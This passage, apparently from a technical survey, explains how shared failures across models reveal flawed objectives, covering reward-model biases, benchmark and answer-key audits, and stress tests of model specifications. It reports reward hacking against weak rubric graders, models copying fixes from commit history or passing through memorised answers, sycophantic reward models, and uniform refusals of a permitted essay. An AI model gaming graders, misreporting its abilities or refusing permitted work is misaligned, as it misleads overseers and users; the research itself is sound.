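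Lists made up about 8 percent of the preferred answers and about 8 percent of the rejected ones, so the data show no overall preference for lists that could explain the rise to 50 percent. Raters may still have favoured something that often accompanies lists, such as covering several points, or the preference for lists may have come from pretraining. The five members had different pretraining seeds, and only three reached about 50 percent, which hints that this outcome was not inevitable given the data.

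The numbers missing from the summaries are probably due to what the labels measure. The reward models for this task had learned to predict whether one text follows from another, and their labels did not measure whether a summary was informative. A summary that contains no numbers cannot get any wrong, so a high score is correct by that standard.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer a general reason why ensembles miss such failures. Members disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where the training data can fit several boundaries. Optimisation can move responses far from that boundary, into regions where every member extrapolates the same way. An investigator can test this by asking people to compare the optimised responses with ordinary ones. If people reject responses that all the reward models score highly, adding those comparisons to the training data should remove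 much of the error.

To test whether pretraining is responsible, an investigator can keep the preference data fixed and change the underlying language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama and Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, also keeping the training settings the same. The Llama reward model ranked words about achievement and independence higher, and the Gemma one ranked words about relationships higher. With one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training but never closed. The original language models already differed in the same way.

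In a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially. After that many pairs, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two. Two published models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a striking gap, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model. These results limit what we can conclude from Eisenstein and colleagues' design, because all five of their pretraining runs used one architecture and drew on one collection of web text. A bias from that text could appear in all 25 reward models.

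In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science questions, using rewards from a grader that checked each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Three strong models from different companies then checked the grader's decisions. When the grader was the weak GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent, so most of the failure came from the weak grader. The rubric can be tested separately by having the same graders judge answers without it.

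Some failures remained after training with the stronger grader. *Checking the Checkers* reports that strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original on 78.4 percent of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubric is the likely source of the remaining failure, because it mostly rewarded the presence of particular content.

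### Biases in current reward models and graders

Researchers have since found shared biases in much newer models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, and three commercial language models used as graders. The researchers rewrote ordinary answers to be longer, more like a list, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Human raters judged the same pairs of original and rewritten answers.

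The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. The training data partly explain this. When only one of two responses in the Skywork data used jargon, raters picked it 54.4 percent of the time, so the reward models seem to have amplified a slight preference, much as Eisenstein and colleagues' models did with length.

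Lists turned out differently in this study. Skywork's raters clearly preferred them, choosing the list 65.5 percent of the time when only one response had one, but the older assistant data showed no such preference. The people who judged the rewritten pairs preferred lists about as often as the reward models did. It would therefore often be wrong to treat a preference for a list as an error here, though this does not justify using lists in half of all answers.

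The commercial graders chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while the reward models stayed close to the human rate of about 50 percent. The reward models trained on the Skywork preferences mostly did not show the graders' bias, so the bias cannot be attributed to those preferences without evidence that the graders learned from them too.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a different kind of agreement with the user. They chose questions that each of five reward models could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. All five also scored a wrong answer lower when it was introduced with an admission of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer contained such an admission. Three of the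 five models came from one developer's training process, so the results don't amount to five independent confirmations.

Reward models no longer all had the same length bias. An older model still overrated long answers, but several newer ones overrated short wrong answers after their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward length. Averaging the scores of such models could hide both errors on a typical question without making any of the models more reliable.

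A further test is to measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it stops using the suspect feature. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each network's internal activity that distinguished doubtful from confident answers, and removed it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, stayed at 70.1 percent, so accurate scoring on that test does not seem to require a penalty for doubt. The same approach could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm, so that bias overlaps with information the models need.

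A policy may not show a reward model's bias straight away. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of those five reward models. The Llama model's expressed confidence did not change until they added a length penalty. Its answers then became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar delay when researchers deliberately put eight biases into judges. Policies took between 68 and 478 training steps to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two. An investigator should therefore test reward models directly as well as observing policies.

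These biases are weaker in stronger graders but do not disappear. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32 percent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 percent.

### Whether more varied ensembles remove shared biases

Adding members to an ensemble of reward models removes only the errors that differ between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves this for policies trained on the ensemble's average score. If the members' errors cancel on average, the policy's true reward approaches the best attainable as the ensemble grows, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* members. If the members share a bias, a larger ensemble instead brings the policy closer to the one that is best under the biased average.

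Members from different families are more promising and help with some biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that graders from all four families tested favoured answers associated with their own family. Because these preferences differ, a balanced panel can partly offset them. For other errors, a mixed panel often provides far fewer independent votes than it has members. Nine judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes in Kohli's study, and Afrin and Shihab's panels of four were equivalent to about 1.5.

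*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a direct test in which a language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average confidence of four models, from four families, that its solution was correct. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong. One of the evaluators was the model in training, so the panel was not fully independent of the policy. But the other three did not change during training, and they did not prevent the fall in accuracy.

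Ensembles can still be worth using. Afrin and Shihab tested every combination drawn from five judges on choosing among up to 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2.8 percentage points and made the winning scores less inflated. But with 32 solutions, choosing by the five judges' average score gave a correct solution for only 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had one available. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly did better than averaging them.

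A small amount of outside evidence helped more in the meta-evaluation experiments. Accuracy remained stable through extended training when the evaluator had the true answers to 10 percent of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it had 1 percent. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof, since the known answers supply information that the evaluators' scores do not contain.

Such evidence is harder to obtain when a prompt has no definite answer. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two outside judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, the two judges would often disagree about whether an ensemble had made a shared error. For summaries and advice, the investigator needs people to judge the optimised responses, using instructions that cover whatever the original labels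 left out.

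## Applying the method to tests and answer keys

In a test or exam, a shared failure is a low score for every solver. Either the task is too hard for all of them, or the grading rejects correct work. Benchmark builders usually guard against faulty grading by checking that a reference solution passes. This proves that a passing solution exists, but a different correct solution may still fail.

### Correct code that fails the tests

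SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the developers fixed the problem, and must write its own fix. Some hidden tests then check that the fix works, and others check that it didn't break anything else.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

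The auditors took the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They judged about 82 of the problems (59.4 percent) flawed, which is 16 percent of the benchmark. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected other working code. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description. Another 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

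A problem from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, shows how a test can require a specific implementation detail. A user complained that Pylint's program for drawing class diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes stating what type of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the developer's tests import that function by name, although the user's report never mentions it.

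A model could read the type hints inside an existing function, or in a new function with another name, and draw the diagram the user wanted. But the hidden tests import `get_annotation`, so they would stop with an import error before checking any diagram. Ten models could write different working programs and all fail with the same error. Once someone has confirmed that one of those programs works, it serves as a reference solution that shows the grader is flawed.

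Another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three bugs in that function. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

The audit is good evidence that such flaws are common among these 138 problems, but weak evidence that failure identifies them. All 64 runs used o3, so they measure its failure rate precisely but don't show whether other models would fail too. OpenAI also reports no audit of the problems that o3 solved reliably. If engineers had found flaws in half of those as well, o3's failures would have been almost useless for finding flawed problems.

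An earlier check used more varied solvers and found fewer flaws. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 problems that none of the top five submissions on the benchmark's leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35 percent) invalid. At that rate, invalid problems among the 85 would make up about 6 percent of the benchmark, and they estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the whole benchmark is invalid.

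The reported flaw rate is lower for problems that defeat five systems (35 percent) than for problems that one model solves unreliably (59.4 percent), the opposite of what one would expect. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because with 40 problems checked, the true rate for the first group is plausibly between 22 and 50 percent, still below 59.4. The reviewers probably had different standards, even though Brand and Denain were deliberately strict and counted doubtful cases as invalid. Error rates from different audits are therefore hard to compare.

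### Comparing unsolved tasks with solved ones

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether tasks that a model never solves are more likely to have faulty tests. It used SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks that developers use for training. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task eight times. Two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then audited the tests without knowing how often the small model had passed. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74 percent of those the small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved.

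The auditing models considered each assertion (a single check within a test). If either model suspected that an assertion required something the task left open, both wrote an alternative fix that followed the description but differed in that detail, and ran the tests on it. A suspicion counted only if the tests rejected such a fix. A model still had to judge whether the alternative was a reasonable reading of the task, so two team members checked a sample without seeing the verdicts. Both team members agreed with the verdict on 33 of 45 suspect assertions. The other 12 all came from tasks that the small model sometimes solved, so the real difference between the two groups may be larger than reported.

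The sample came from a pool of 1,413 tasks, 54 percent of which the small model never solved in eight attempts. In that pool, 71 percent of the never-solved tasks were flawed, as were 18 percent of the rest. So the model never solved about 82 percent of the flawed tasks and about 29 percent of the sound ones, which means that eight failures out of eight multiply the odds of a flaw by about 2.8. The pool leaves out tasks that the model always solved, so the factor for the whole collection is probably higher.

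Failure was stronger evidence of a flawed task when the model had more chances to succeed. Zhang and colleagues gave the small model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at the tasks it had never solved. Of the tasks it still could not solve, 79 percent were flawed, compared with 34 percent of those it now solved at least once.

They also repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. On those tasks, the small model then passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding one sentence raised its passes from zero to seven.

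Shared failure can just as well point to a lack of skill. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) asked three Claude models to find inputs that crash open-source programs. All three failed on 13 of the 77 challenges. For every challenge, the benchmark's builders had an input that crashed the program in three out of three runs in the same set-up, so success was possible.

SWE-bench has reference solutions too, but its tests can depend on how one developer happened to write the code. The crash benchmark accepts almost any repeatable crash outside the test harness, including previously unreported ones, so it has few ways to reject a good answer. So the 13 failures are probably capability failures, at least within the time allowed, though three models from one company may share a blind spot.

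Sheng and colleagues give unsolved challenges five times the weight of the easiest ones when scoring a model. That is reasonable when the grader accepts nearly every valid answer. In SWE-Gym, the same rule would give the most weight to the tasks most likely to be flawed.

### Solvers that have seen the answers

Normally, one successful solver shows that an objective can be met. With hidden tests, this holds only if the solver worked from the task it was given. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible.

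One of these came from the web framework Django. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It had apparently learned the missing requirement from public material about Django during training.

This is contamination, which means that a model's training data included the benchmark's problems, their solutions or closely related text. Contamination can hide a flaw because an unfair task looks fair once one solver passes it. An investigator who included GPT-5.2 among the solvers and listed only the problems that all of them failed would have missed these 31.

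To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. The three were versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model could reproduce the developers' fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's identifier.

The investigator should therefore check whether a passing solver could have worked out every requirement from the description and the code. In the Django case, the model's written reasoning showed that it had used outside information. When no written reasoning is available, an unexplained name or phrase that exactly matches the developers' version is a warning sign.

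### Faulty tasks that models pass

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described a second audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. This audit did not start from a list of failures.

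AI agents that could run the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and identified 249 broken tasks (34.1 percent). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

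A model that passes 80.3 percent of 731 tasks fails about 144. Even if all of those failures fell on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent review flagged as broken, and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers flagged. An audit restricted to that model's failures would have missed the broken tasks it passed.

Some of these tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, but the agent review put only about 30 tasks in that category. The model therefore passed at least 26 others despite a misleading description, a missing requirement or an overly strict test. The reviewers may have been too harsh, or the model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it or copied a solution. According to The Decoder, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took the solution from a project's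 commit history, the record of past changes to its code.

OpenAI does not report reviewing the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. Reviewing a random sample of them, or planting a few flaws on purpose, would have shown how many flawed tasks the filter missed.

A search for low scores misses lenient tests because they raise scores. If every solver makes the same mistake and no test checks for it, they all pass. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that 26 percent of the distinct passing fixes were wrong. They counted a fix as wrong only if both auditing models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it had changed something the developers' fix left unchanged. The share was between 19 and 36 percent at every level of difficulty, so a task's pass rate gives little indication of whether its tests are lenient.

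An investigator looking for lenient tests has to start from the answers that passed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated plausible but wrong fixes for SWE-bench Verified and wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about 20 percent of the fixes that had previously passed. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, and its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

Stricter tests can in turn reject good work. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that added tests may reject valid alternative fixes, especially when the expected results come from the developers' code. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 fixes judged correct had different code from the developers' version. Fixes that the new tests reject therefore need the same checking as those that failed the old tests.

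### Agreement on one wrong answer

For multiple-choice questions, the simplest method is to search for questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a small case with 73 statistics questions from three exams. The researchers flagged every question that at most one model had answered correctly and checked it against the original exam. Two of these questions had wrong answer keys. The others were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models were not given.

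When every model fails a question, their choices can help explain why. If the models all choose different options, at most one of them can be right, and the question is probably hard or unclear. If they all choose the same option, a wrong key would explain both the failures and the agreement.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova et al., 2026) used the saved answers of three models to search for this pattern in MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9 percent), every readable answer was the same option, and that option was not the key. All three models gave readable answers on 117 of these questions, and only two did on the other 17. An early version of the paper's software found only 12 such questions because it sometimes recorded the key as the model's own answer.

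These models often made the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found for language models in general. When two models were both wrong according to the answer key, they picked the same wrong option in 64 to 74 percent of cases. After Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the answers between questions, the figure was 26 to 27 percent.

Among three models' answers, either no pairs match, one pair matches or all three do. If pairs match 69 percent of the time, the middle of the observed range, all three models must agree at least (3 × 0.69 − 1) / 2 = 53.5 percent of the time. If this minimum also holds when the key is right, and the models all choose the right answer when the key is wrong, their agreement multiplies the odds that the key is wrong by at most 1.9, compared with 9 if they picked among the wrong options at random. The true factor could be somewhat higher, since the observed matches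 include questions where the key is wrong and the models agree because they are right.

Ding describes a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for which the answer key is B but all four models tested answered D. The key could be wrong, or the models could all have made the same mistake. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore call their 134 questions candidates until people have reviewed them.

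Agreement among failures is more informative in code than in a quiz, because a program can go wrong in many more ways than a question has options. Zhang and colleagues describe a task from the data library pandas that requires a warning about an outdated feature but does not specify the wording. In one set of eight attempts, every program added a warning. The two that passed used the developers' exact sentence, and four others failed only the test that checked for that sentence. When different programs fail only the same check, that check is the first thing to inspect.

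### How the answers change with ability

A wrong key also reverses the usual relation between skill and score, because stronger solvers match it less often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a test on this. Item response theory is a set of methods from exam statistics that estimate how able each test-taker is and how each question behaves, using only the table of right and wrong answers. Land and Bikel describe each question by a curve with four parameters:

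P(model matches the key) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the model's ability. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its floor *c* and its ceiling *d*, and *a* sets the curve's steepness. The floor is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, which is about 25 percent for guesses among four options. The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it.

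On a four-option question with *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25, models with abilities of −1, 0 and 2 match a correct key (*d* = 1) about 34, 62 and 99 percent of the time. They match a wrong key (*d* = 0) about 22, 12 and less than 1 percent of the time.

The procedure has three steps. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. They first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 questions on which better models generally did better, so that faulty keys would not distort the scale. Next, they held the abilities fixed and fitted two curves to each question, one with the ceiling forced to 1 and one with it forced to 0. Finally, they calculated

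score = *L*(*d* = 0) − *L*(*d* = 1),

where *L* is the average logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to what each model actually did. A positive score means that the curve for a wrong key fits better.

For example, suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the two weaker ones match the key. With the ceiling at 0, a curve that drops steeply in the middle gives every result a probability close to 1, so *L* is about 0. With the ceiling at 1, the curve cannot fall. The best fit stays near 50 percent for all four models, so *L* is about ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is therefore about 0.69. If only the two stronger models had matched the key, it would be about −0.69.

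Estimating the ceiling freely gives little basis for ranking, because most of the estimates bunch at 0 or 1. The fitting can also settle on the wrong solution. For one question with a wrong key, it produced a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious. The forced comparison identified this question correctly.

Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the 200 questions with the highest scores after reading up to three models' arguments for the key and up to three for the main alternative. It found the key wrong in 95 percent of them, leaving aside those with no single best answer. One of the questions, which GPT-5.4 could check easily, asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key gives 150, but the right answer is 240, which is not among the options. The benchmark's builders had copied the mistake from GSM8K, an older collection of school mathematics problems.

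The 95 percent figure depends on a judge, GPT-5.4, that is also on the panel and may share its errors. The method flags questions on which strong models reject the key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, but as Land and Bikel acknowledge, this doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share. They also read the higher-scoring questions themselves, except those in GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 was sometimes led to endorse a key when the question had no single best answer.

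The method also needs many models. Land and Bikel repeated it with smaller panels and compared it with simply counting how often the ten strongest models missed the key:

| Models in the panel | Wrong keys in the top 100, curve comparison | Wrong keys in the top 100, ten strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

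With 15 models or fewer, the curves have no advantage over the count. Even with the full panel, the count finds most of what the curves find, so an investigator who can't fit thousands of curves loses fairly little. Counting the misses of all 114 models equally works less well, at 80 percent, because weak models also miss questions that are merely hard.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same reversal in correlations. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that get one question right should be more likely to get the others right. The paper flags the questions whose results correlate weakly or negatively with the rest.

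One of the questions found, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, asks in Australian slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. It tests whether models will write a harmful stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest rate, they confirmed flaws in 84 percent of those questions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 95 percent for Land and Bikel's method, which comes from one ranking across seven benchmarks with a model as judge.

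The correlation method catches faults in the grading software as well as in the answer key. In a GSM8K question about the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. People judged about 30 of the first 100 questions in that benchmark invalid, almost all because of grading faults. Such errors can greatly affect a model's ranking. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score on GSM8K to the second-highest after the benchmark was revised.

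A sound question can also produce a negative correlation if it tests a different skill from the other questions. Because similar models add little information, Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

An investigator can use known wrong keys to detect contaminated solvers. On preference questions, where the task is to choose the best of several responses, Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78 percent of the keys their method had flagged, while similar reward models matched 38 percent. The model may have learned the benchmark's labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that kind of test. Its training data are not public, so nobody outside the company can tell which. Either way, an investigator should not count its agreement with a key as evidence that the key is right.

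### Questions that every model gets wrong

Both statistical methods fail when every model misses a question, because the results then don't vary with ability and there is no correlation to calculate. Land and Bikel removed such questions before fitting their curves and read them separately. All 108 generative models in the panel disagreed with the key on 27 questions. They judged that 22 of these keys were wrong and that the other five questions were matters of taste.

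This is much stronger evidence than three models agreeing on MMStar, because the panel ranged from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to the best available. But 15 of the 22 wrong keys come from one part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether graders prefer style to substance. Its builders paired a very short answer, marked as better, with a long, detailed one into which they had tried to insert errors.

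Land and Bikel argue that these short answers often fail to do the task at all. In one pair, a user asks for a sorting program in the language Lean, and the answer marked as better is one sentence with no code. The key does look wrong there. But for less extreme pairs, a shared preference for detail among the models would produce the same unanimous vote, and the people who read the answers afterwards may have that preference as well.

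For GPQA, by contrast, Land and Bikel presumed that the keys were right, because the keys come from experts and the benchmark includes a question only if two other experts also answered it correctly. Their method still flagged six of the 165 questions. On these, weak models answered almost at random while strong ones converged on the same plausible wrong option, a pattern that a wrong key would also produce.

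They count the six as false alarms, but nobody has re-examined the keys, and some of the keys could be wrong. The models' answers cannot show whether a key is wrong, no matter how many models are used. A specialist would have to work out each answer without seeing the key or the option the models prefer.

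## Applying the method to written rules for language models

Many requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers write a document, called a *model specification* or a *constitution*, that describes how they want a model to behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it combines hard rules that users cannot override, defaults that they can change, and short examples of good and bad answers. Each rule has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

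Developers have to turn these rules into training signals, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. In constitutional AI, a model uses the rules to criticise and revise its own answers, then learns from an AI judge that compares answers using the same rules. Rule-based rewards break the rules into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains profanity, and combine the results into a score. Deliberative alignment teaches the model to reason through the rules before it answers.

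The objective therefore consists of the written rules and the judges and training examples that apply them. If every model breaks the same rule, the cause may be the rule's wording, a judge's reading of it, or training that doesn't match it.

### Forcing a choice between two values

Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that audited SWE-Gym, looked for unclear rules by searching for scenarios in which models disagree. Models trained on an unclear rule receive inconsistent signals and may learn different behaviour, as solvers can under any underspecified objective.

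The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote requests that no answer could satisfy without giving up some of one value for the other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Because neutral requests rarely push models to extremes, the researchers added two versions of each in which the user strongly favours one value. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

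Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus drafted a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers used this scale to score every answer on both values and defined disagreement as

*D* = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores.

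Suppose five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 0 on one value, and 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 on the other. The standard deviations are about 2.6 and 0.5, so *D*, the larger of the two, is 2.6. Zhang and colleagues counted a *D* of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. At that level, at least two models must be three or more points apart on one of the values.

Next they checked whether the five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's own specification. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the full specification, the scenario and one answer, and called the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer counted as flagged if at least two judges chose something other than "compliant". The researchers ran this check on 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups:

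| Scenarios | All five models passed | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The judges flagged all five OpenAI models in 0.7 percent of scenarios sampled at the lowest level of disagreement among the models and 9.7 percent at the highest.

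Zhang and colleagues argue that these unanimous failures usually reveal a problem in the rules. If the rules are clear and consistent, at least one of five quite different answers should comply. If none does, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. As in the Pylint task, the suspected fault is a wrongful rejection, and the suspicion comes from the variety of the rejected answers.

### Four combinations of behaviour and compliance

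Comparing how much the answers vary with whether they comply gives four cases:

| | All answers comply | All answers break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied answers** | A user in danger wants to build a weapon for self-defence. Some models only refuse, while others add safety advice. The rules may be too coarse. | A user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stresses fairness and another the market. The rules may conflict or be unclear. |
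| **Uniform answers** | All the models decline to explain how to make a firearm from household items. The rule appears clear. | All the models refuse to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The cause may be the rules or shared training. |

The firearm refusal and the self-defence advice come from the same scenario because Zhang and colleagues give no separate example of uniform, compliant answers. The models agreed on the part of the request that the rules clearly cover and differed on the part the rules leave open.

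Varied answers that all comply suggest an underspecified objective. An answer with practical safety advice is probably more useful to someone in danger than a bare refusal, but the judges rated the two equally compliant with the specification. Training on those ratings would not steer a model toward the more useful answer.

In the pricing scenario, the judges found that both answers broke the rules against taking sides and having an agenda. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a truly neutral position may not exist on such questions. They may be right, but an answer that set out both arguments and left the decision to the user might have complied. A stronger example of a conflict is a request for information that could help either legitimate research or someone planning harm. Answering may break a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. The specification did not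 list this risk among its restrictions, so it did not settle which rule applied.

### The refused vaccine essay

All five OpenAI models refused to write the vaccine essay, although the specification tells them to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. The specification also includes an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusal contradicts the specification and exposes a tension between its rules on factual accuracy and its rules on presenting different perspectives.

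If the text permits the essay, the text did not cause the refusal. The five models came from one company and probably shared much of their training data and safety training. Either could have taught them all to refuse requests about vaccine harms. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the text is at fault.

The refusal may also be defensible. The tobacco example is a weak comparison, because a business plan can be accurate, while an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good would mislead its readers. The specification also calls for emphasis on positions with the strongest scientific support. Zhang and colleagues point to growing public controversy over vaccines, but that alone does not change the scientific evidence.

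An investigator could separate these explanations by first asking several people whether the rules allow the essay. If they agree that the rules allow it, the investigator could quote the relevant rule to the model and repeat the request. If the model then writes the essay, it was already able to comply, which suggests that the fault is in its training. If people cannot agree, the text of the rules is part of the problem, whatever the models learned.

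### How far to trust the judges

The three judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. On average, two judges reached the same verdict 72.3 percent of the time, but judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

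κ = (0.723 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520) = 0.42.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

The result therefore depends heavily on how the researchers combine the judges' verdicts. At the highest level of disagreement among the models, a majority of judges flagged all five answers in 9.7 percent of scenarios. The figure rises to 49.4 percent if one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer.

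Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the conflicting verdicts to different readings of the rules rather than to carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. One judge, o3, accepted it because it contained nothing false, but another, Claude 4 Sonnet, objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The specification was unclear about whether an omission can break a rule about accuracy, and the judges' disagreement revealed that gap.

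But some disagreement comes from the judges. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged about a third more answers than either other judge, which suggests it applied a stricter standard overall. One judge, o3, was also one of the five models under test. And if two judges misread a rule in the same way, they can flag all five answers in a scenario even though the rule is clear and some of the answers follow it.

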